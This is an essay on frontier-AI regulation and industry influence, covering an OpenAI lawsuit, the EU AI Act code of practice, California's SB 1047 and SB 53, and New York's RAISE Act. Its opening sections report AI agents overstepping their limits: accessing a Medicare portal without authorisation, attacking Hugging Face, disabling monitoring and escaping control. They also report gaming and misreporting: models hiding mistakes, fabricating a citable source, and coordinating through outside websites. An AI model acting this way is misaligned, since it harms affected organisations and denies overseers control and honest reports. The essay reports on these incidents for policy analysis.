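A company that tests its own models is often the first, and sometimes the only one, to know when a test goes wrong. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine in an internal test. The agent retrieved some non-public data, including internal file names, but OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

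The government later tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the incident. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

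Almost 12 weeks passed between the access and the warning. For nearly eight weeks, OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done, which points to poor monitoring rather than concealment. But it knew for at least the last four. OpenAI said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It could have sent a short warning on the first day once it knew, and the details later. OpenAI has since conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

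Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, also objected to how OpenAI had told the government. The company had written to the agency's mailbox for public tip-offs, and nobody noticed the message until the next afternoon. The government was slow too. Its staff took until 15 September to confirm the weakness, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the incident until 19 September. The agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. This may have been a sensible precaution while his staff investigated, but it shows that a government can have its own reasons to keep an incident quiet.

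### OpenAI's scheme for reporting misbehaviour

On 16 September, six days after that email, OpenAI introduced a voluntary scheme for reporting misalignment, which it defines broadly as behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with reports on six cases. In one, a model that could not find a public source for an answer uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite that file. In others, models hid their mistakes or used outside websites to share information with each other.

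OpenAI had promised the scheme under pressure. Earlier that month, outside researchers reported that its agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into a software repository, only after outsiders made them public.

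Under the scheme, any employee can flag a possible incident, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a little more investigation within 12. It has set no deadline for complex cases, such as those where it may need to notify another organisation.

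The scheme improves on OpenAI's earlier practice, which the company called "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Deadlines make delays easier to notice, and employees now have a recognised way to raise a case. But the most serious incidents are likely to fall into the track without a deadline. OpenAI said its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, would have gone there. The Medicare incident probably would have too, since it involved another organisation's systems. It was not among the six cases OpenAI published that day.

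A company may have good reason to delay a public report, because disclosing a weakness in another organisation's computers before that organisation has fixed it may let others exploit it. This doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the organisation affected. A stricter scheme could set a deadline of a few days for the warning and a longer one for publication.

The scheme also leaves outsiders unable to judge how common such incidents are. OpenAI said its first six reports were not comprehensive and should not be used to measure frequency. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. It is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government. The same article says Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported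 incidents months after they happened.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleged that the company had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His two legal claims are that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a community, and that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about how safely it worked.

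The second claim could give voluntary promises some legal force. Even if no law requires a company to promise careful testing, a court might find that it deceived people if it publicly makes that promise and breaks it. Bonta says OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

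According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, the number shows the scale better than the six cases in OpenAI's first batch of reports. Bonta's office had served the company with an investigative subpoena for information in October.

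In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified, and that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand and address the problem. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its new reporting scheme. Other companies' late disclosures support the first claim, but they do not settle whether OpenAI's statements about its own testing were true, and most of the steps it listed came after the attack. No court had ruled on the lawsuit's claims when it was filed.

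The state is asking the court to order changes to how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000 in penalties. The court might count violations differently, but the required changes and the surrender of profits would probably matter much more to a company of OpenAI's size.

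California's attorney general sued one of the state's two biggest sources of AI investment, even though relying so heavily on two companies makes a state an obvious candidate for regulatory capture. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

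The lawsuit may also discourage candour. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company had disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less and make vaguer promises. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce that temptation, because staying quiet would then be illegal.

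## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union chose to regulate frontier AI by law instead of relying on companies' promises. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mostly concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. One part covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, whatever people use them for. Companies have lobbied over that part since 2022, and enough of their documents have become public to compare their requests with the rules that followed.

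### OpenAI's white paper of 2022

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021. The proposal placed the strictest duties, including human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Lawmakers then considered whether general-purpose systems should count as high-risk by default.

In 2022, OpenAI lobbied the EU to narrow the range of AI systems that the Act would treat as high-risk. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes this lobbying, using documents that Time magazine obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. In September, the company sent a seven-page white paper to officials at the Commission and at the Council, which represents the member states' governments. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk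 by itself but could be used in high-risk ways. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It also argued that some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check, should not count as high-risk.

The European Parliament's position for negotiations with the governments, approved in June 2023, largely matched these requests. It no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk, it left out the amendment, and it added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions.

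OpenAI clearly wanted this outcome and lobbied for it. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing, so the white paper may not have been what persuaded lawmakers. It is also unclear whether the public lost out. Parliament's text created a new category for foundation models (powerful models trained on large amounts of data), whose developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose copyrighted training material. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no duties specific to such models. OpenAI, which told Time it supported the new category, therefore avoided the high-risk label but faced more regulation than the Commission had first proposed.

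### France, Germany and Italy ask for self-regulation

In November 2023, near the end of negotiations, the three biggest EU countries asked for much weaker rules on foundation models. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) described their joint paper, which proposed codes of conduct with no penalties at first and would require developers to produce model cards describing their models. According to TechInformed, the governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology itself. OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier.

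The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) described the governments' position as a sudden U-turn under pressure from national AI companies. It named the French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha, which feared that strict rules would put them at a huge disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors. Parliament's representatives reportedly left a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

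The reversal suggests industry influence, but the governments also wanted Europe to have AI companies that could compete with OpenAI and Google. A minister with that aim might oppose strict rules without prompting from Mistral. Records of meetings, or papers showing what each government thought before the companies approached it, would help distinguish between these explanations.

The three governments got only part of what they wanted. In December 2023, after 36 hours of talks, negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models but left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice.

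### Two tiers of duties

Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand chips that each performed 400 trillion operations a second would reach this threshold in about 29 days. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can change the threshold.

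Regulators can estimate computing power before a model's release, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The experts who wrote the code's safety rules assumed that the upper tier would cover 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the rules, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to consider several remedies, including a new threshold. Raising the threshold would benefit companies, but it would also follow the advice of experts who want strong rules for the most advanced models.

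### How the code was written

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft the code. About 1,000 participants commented through meetings and workshops. The experts published a third draft in March 2025 and the final version in July.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, argued that model providers had much better access than everyone else. Both groups campaign against corporate influence and relied on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. Model providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs. Fifteen of the companies invited, nearly half the total, were American. About 350 other organisations attended larger meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Sources said that the organisers had promised to share the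 minutes of the providers' workshops but did not. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft.

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. The companies would have to carry out the tests, so the chairs had good reason to consult them in detail. But without the minutes, other participants could not respond to what the companies had said.

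The gap may have widened near the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that a few leading American companies had received private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired from a senior Commission post, so he may have been well placed to know, but the article is an opinion piece arguing for a stronger code.

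The campaign groups also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to help run the process. One, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working on the code. Another, Intellera, belongs to Accenture, which works with several model providers. The paying members of the third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The consultants prepared meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written comments, which gave them a chance to influence what the chairs read. The investigation does not show that they slanted anything. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could compromise the consultants' work.

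In June 2025 the groups prepared to take this objection to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). They said the Commission had still not responded to their criticism from April (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). The Commission had stressed publicly that independent experts wrote the code.

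### What the companies asked for and what they got

Companies lobbied national governments as well as the chairs. Google Germany's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), an entry in the German lobbying register, records that the company sent a two-page paper to the finance ministry on 17 February 2025, about three weeks before the third draft. In that paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, Google objected to many parts of the second draft. Its requests and those in the leaked papers can be compared with the later texts:

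| Issue | What the companies wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Google and Microsoft wanted it moved to the optional risks | The third draft moved it |
| Performance indicators | Google said they would distract from real safety work | The third draft dropped them |
| Copyright checks on other people's datasets | Google wanted a duty of "reasonable efforts" only | The third draft adopted that standard |
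| Energy use | Google called detailed disclosure disproportionate | The final code seems to exempt providers in some circumstances |
| Outside risk assessment | Google opposed making it mandatory | The final code requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions |

The change on discrimination comes closest to meeting all four conditions for capture. Google and Microsoft asked for it in identical words, and it appeared in the next draft. The Act also provides a standard for judging the change, because its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the advocacy group CDT, makes this point.

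But the chairs may have had a legal reason for the change. The Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate too. The final code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also tells companies to consider discrimination when they look for other risks, but leaves them much more discretion.

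A member of the European Parliament complained that the code seemed to excuse some providers from keeping records on energy use that the Act requires. The Commission replied that it could only approve or reject the code as a whole. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked for a meeting by 20 March 2026. If the complaint is right, a voluntary code has weakened a duty that elected lawmakers adopted, and that would be more clearly a loss to the public than a disputed choice between risks.

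Pressure came from the US government as well as the companies. Its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the code (Euronews, 2025). The Commission also had its own plans to cut red tape, which the European Parliament's research service traced to a wider drive for competitiveness and to a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister (EPRS, 2025). Any of these might have produced a softer text.

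Companies had unusual bargaining power over the code because it was voluntary, whereas a binding rule would not have needed their agreement. The Commission wanted well-known companies to sign, and Meta said in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not. One civil society representative told the campaign groups that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign".

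### The rule on outside evaluation

Companies opposed compulsory outside evaluation partly because they thought it went beyond the law. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, but one of its recitals (explanatory notes) allows internal or external testing, as appropriate. Google also warned that mandatory assessments could expose trade secrets and cause bottlenecks, though it wrote in its paper that "independent testing should be preferred".

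The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) kept the rule that a company must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The company must give the evaluators enough time and suitable access, including, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Britain's institute is not guaranteed such access or time.

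A company can skip outside evaluation for a given risk in two situations:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, and know of no difference that would materially increase the risk.
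- The company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

A developer that releases a smaller, cheaper version of its best model can probably skip the outside evaluation if the new version scores lower on every relevant test and has equally good safeguards. It could not easily do so for a new model that is much better at hacking than anything it has released before. A weakness of this comparison is that the older model can be one that went on sale before the code existed, even if no outsider ever tested it, provided there is no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

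The search exception also depends on the company's good faith, since it could offer terms that qualified evaluators would refuse. It must justify any exception to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and explain its choice of evaluator when it appoints one. The company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether to release the model.

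The final rule was stricter than the third draft in one important respect, because it did not let companies avoid outside assessment by citing their own expertise. The campaign group WITNESS (2025) had complained about this exception in the third draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute, commenting on a later version of the code, welcomed changes from the previous draft that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment, but thought the safeguards as a whole had become much weaker since the first draft.

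The search exception, with its period of twenty business days, resembles a proposal by interface, a European think tank, which wanted outside assessment by default unless a company could find no qualified assessor within four weeks. As with Google's requests, the resemblance does not prove influence, but the code also contained ideas proposed by participants other than companies.

### Who signed

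The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board later approved it as an adequate way to comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission in some other way that they do.

Google said the code's final text came "closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*, but it still worried about copyright, trade secrets and delays. Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, found the code simpler than the early drafts but said its testing duties were still too broad and vague. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, said in IAPP's *European Commission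 receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that model providers had "obtained important concessions", but he also thought lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

These reactions suggest that companies weakened parts of the code, but do not support a claim of strong capture. The public is probably better off with the code, because without it the Act's broad duties would still apply, but companies would have more room to decide what those duties meant.

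### Standards committees and the delay of the high-risk rules

Technical standards, rather than the Act itself, provide much of the detail for high-risk systems. A company that follows an approved European standard is presumed to comply with the legal duties the standard covers. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write the standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, which send experts to a joint technical committee.

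Employers usually pay for the time their experts spend on this work. That gives large companies an advantage over charities and universities, which may struggle to release someone for years of meetings. The process is hard for outsiders to follow, and the European Ombudsman has reported shortcomings in transparency over the adoption of the AI standards, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026).

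The standards were late, which strengthened the case for delaying the rules that depended on them. Businesses had pressed for a delay of the Act in mid-2025, and the Commission had refused. But on 19 November 2025 it proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of the Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties were due. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026), the Omnibus moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

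The delay undercuts the companies' and the three governments' earlier argument that rules should target risky uses of AI rather than the models themselves. The duties on models now apply, but people whose job or loan applications go through a high-risk system will not get the protections aimed at such uses until at least December 2027.

Businesses asked for this delay and got it within months. But the Commission also had a practical reason to delay, because the standards were late, and a political reason in its competitiveness plans. The US government had also pushed for a pause. Whether the delay harmed the public depends on how well the duties would have worked without standards. The Omnibus also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so it was not purely a concession to industry.

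### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The testing institutes in Britain and the United States have no comparable powers.

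Enforcement depends on the AI Office having enough people who understand the evidence. The chairs of the code's safety chapter praised its staff in 2025 but warned that there were too few of them and that nobody had the job of following the latest developments in AI. They wanted the safety unit to grow to 100 people. A smaller team would have to rely heavily on companies' own reports, and such dependence leads to information capture. The code provides a partial check by letting the office ask for random samples of what a model did during tests.

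Campaigners also worry about who advises the Commission. The EU Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into the appointment of the Commission's AI envoy, according to Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*. A researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory alleged that the envoy held several board seats and owned millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies. These are serious potential conflicts of interest, but they would be evidence of capture only if the envoy's advice changed how the Commission applied the law.

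The Commission may also hesitate to fine American companies for fear of retaliation. In February 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined large American technology companies. If the Commission let a clear breach go unpunished for that reason, the company would benefit without necessarily having done anything to capture its regulator. The case for calling this capture would be much stronger if the company had asked the administration to make the threat.

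## State AI laws in California and New York, and who gains from them

Some US states have moved faster than Congress to regulate frontier AI. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have turned parts of AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties in California. Companies and investors lobbied over it for months, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. California and New York have since adopted milder laws.

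Critics have accused the AI industry both of weakening the rules and of wanting rules that smaller rivals could not afford to obey. Readers can check both accusations against the bill's successive drafts and the companies' letters.

### What SB 1047 first required

Wiener's first draft of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It also covered models likely to perform about as well, regardless of cost.

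Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. These included helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties and enabling cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. A developer that could rule them out had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise it had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down promptly, including copies and modified versions. The draft didn't make clear whether this included copies that other people had downloaded, which worried developers of open models (those that anyone can download and change).

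The draft would also have let the attorney general sue a developer for breaking the rules before any harm occurred. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

### Who asked for the changes

Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August. By July it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and an Assembly committee had proposed yearly outside audits.

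Anthropic (2024) then sent the Assembly a detailed list of requests, dated 23 July. It wanted the state to require large developers to publish a safety protocol but let each company decide its contents. The state would act before harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent danger of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, a company with a poor protocol would be more likely to be liable. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too young a field for officials to know which measures worked. The company had found many ambiguities in its own framework when it first applied it to a product.

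Wiener announced major amendments on 15 August. The table compares his first draft with the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the version that reached Newsom:

| Provision | First draft | Final bill | Who asked for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs | Probably startups and open-source developers |
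| Shutdown | All copies | Copies the developer controls | Probably open-source developers |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 | An Assembly committee, which proposed 2028 |
| Fines before harm | Yes | Only for an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| New agency | Frontier Model Division | A board overseeing an existing agency | Anthropic, which wanted no new agency |
| Perjury | Yes | No | Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz |
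| Public price lists for models and computing | Yes | No | Anthropic, startups and larger companies |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | Anthropic, which wanted 15 days |

The first two attributions are uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that Wiener had promised changes to meet open-source developers' concerns, so those developers are the most likely source. The attribution for audits is clearer, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists them among its own amendments in its analysis.

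Anthropic's influence is easier to trace because it made dated requests, and Wiener granted several of them three weeks later. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that the bill was about halfway between its original form and the version it had suggested. Wiener said the amendments addressed "core concerns from industry leaders", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). But other groups wanted some of the same changes. Calvin writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that several stakeholders had worried about the cost and bureaucracy of a new agency. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, so he had a reason to present the amendments as sensible compromises.

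Legislators restricted fines more than Anthropic had asked them to. Suppose a developer spent $200 million on computing power for a model and never published its safety protocol. Anthropic would have let the state penalise that failure. Under the final bill, the attorney general could ask a court to order the company to publish, but could seek a fine of up to $20 million only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

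Whether this hurt the public depends on how well fines work before and after a disaster. Officials who fine companies too early may force them to run useless tests, as Anthropic feared. But a fine after a disaster comes too late for the victims, and a company may not be able to pay for the damage if thousands of people die. The final bill kept some protection by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and letting the attorney general ask a court to stop it.

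### The companies' positions

Most of the large developers still opposed the bill. In a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to the burden on open models. The Markup (2024) reported that Google and Microsoft also sent lawmakers long letters of opposition.

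In an August letter, OpenAI (2024) argued that regulation of frontier models should be federal because weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security. It warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and suggested that states could deal with deepfakes and bias in hiring instead. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected in the letter to state agencies enforcing safety protocols but did not ask to change what the protocols had to contain.

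Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, argued that the bill would hurt startups because they have to pay outside counsel to handle compliance, while large companies have "armies of lawyers". It dismissed the $100 million threshold as largely meaningless because many startups had raised more than that to train models. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of one model, and a startup may spread its investors' money over several models, salaries and data. The firm's objection about modified models was stronger. The version of the bill it was criticising set no minimum cost for some of them, so a startup that adapted a large open model might have taken on legal duties. The August amendments exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to adapt a model.

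Some smaller organisations had similar worries. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the goal of responsible development but asked Wiener to change the bill so that it would not harm open-source work.

Anthropic, the exception among the large developers, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, also gave the bill cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

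### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He thought any rules should be based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

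Fortune (2024) had reported in July that opponents also said the bill should focus on how people use models. But Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. His point about small models would, if anything, justify a law that covered more companies.

Google, Meta and OpenAI got the outcome they wanted, but it is unclear how much their lobbying contributed. Prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill. Newsom began his explanation by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and a governor in that position may worry about driving them away whether or not they lobby him. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had encouraged that worry by warning that companies would leave.

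Senator Scott Wiener said the veto left companies with no binding restrictions from US policymakers. He added in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

### California's second attempt

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had called SB 1047 "troubling" and warned that it might protect big technology companies. Bloomberg Law noted that her institute received money from companies including Google and IBM. The group nevertheless recommended new duties for developers, and Wiener used its recommendations in a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

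SB 53 requires the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. It kept SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster but dropped that bill's shutdown requirement, yearly outside audits, board, and ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Legislators have since returned to audits in other bills, including California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315.

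SB 53 closely resembles Anthropic's proposal of July 2024. A large developer writes and publishes its own framework, and faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks the framework or lies about it. The normal deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, which Anthropic had requested in place of 72 hours. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. But legislators left out the part of Anthropic's proposal that would have made companies share liability for a catastrophe.

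SB 53 also makes Newsom's explanation of his veto less convincing. He had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the most expensive models, yet SB 53 is at least as narrow. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom may have cared more about how demanding the duties were than about which models they covered.

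### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. One of its two main sponsors was Alex Bores, a state Assembly member who later ran for Congress and lost. The act required large developers to publish safety protocols and banned them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage.

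In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators later amend it. Governor Kathy Hochul did this in December 2025, and the legislature passed the agreed amendments in 2026. They brought the act close to SB 53 but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents:

| | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | $100 million in computing costs for a model | $500 million in revenue | $100 million in computing costs across a developer's frontier models | $500 million in revenue |
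| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, if it causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

The amendments also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The legislature's first version had not included this office. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

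Technology companies and investors had lobbied Hochul for changes. She also had a practical reason to follow California, since companies can obey two similar laws more easily than two different ones. She negotiated with legislators in private, so it is hard to say whether the lobbying or the practical reason mattered more. Most of the amendments favoured the companies, but the oversight office gives New York a way to build expertise, which SB 53 does not provide.

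### The argument that regulation protects large companies

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should require developers to have a licence for AI models above a certain level of capability. He said the rules should leave less capable models alone, but critics saw the proposal as an attempt to keep out competitors. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.

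Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made the same accusation in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), using an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1983 Yandle described how Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because legal shops could not compete with them that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also enriched the bootleggers. In Andreessen's version, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and executives who want protection from startups are the bootleggers. Thomas Metcalf's paper *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) also examines the risk that safety rules will serve the industry.

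*Law Proofing the Future* argues more broadly that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established companies. It recommends instead that courts apply general laws, such as those on negligence and fraud. But small companies might not do better under that system, because negligence law does not exempt companies below a certain size.

Compliance costs can favour large companies. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year in testing, paperwork and lawyers. A company with yearly revenue of $500 million would spend 1 percent of it on compliance, while one with $40 billion would spend 0.0125 percent, a share 80 times smaller. The larger company might gladly pay $5 million if the same cost drove its rival out of the market.

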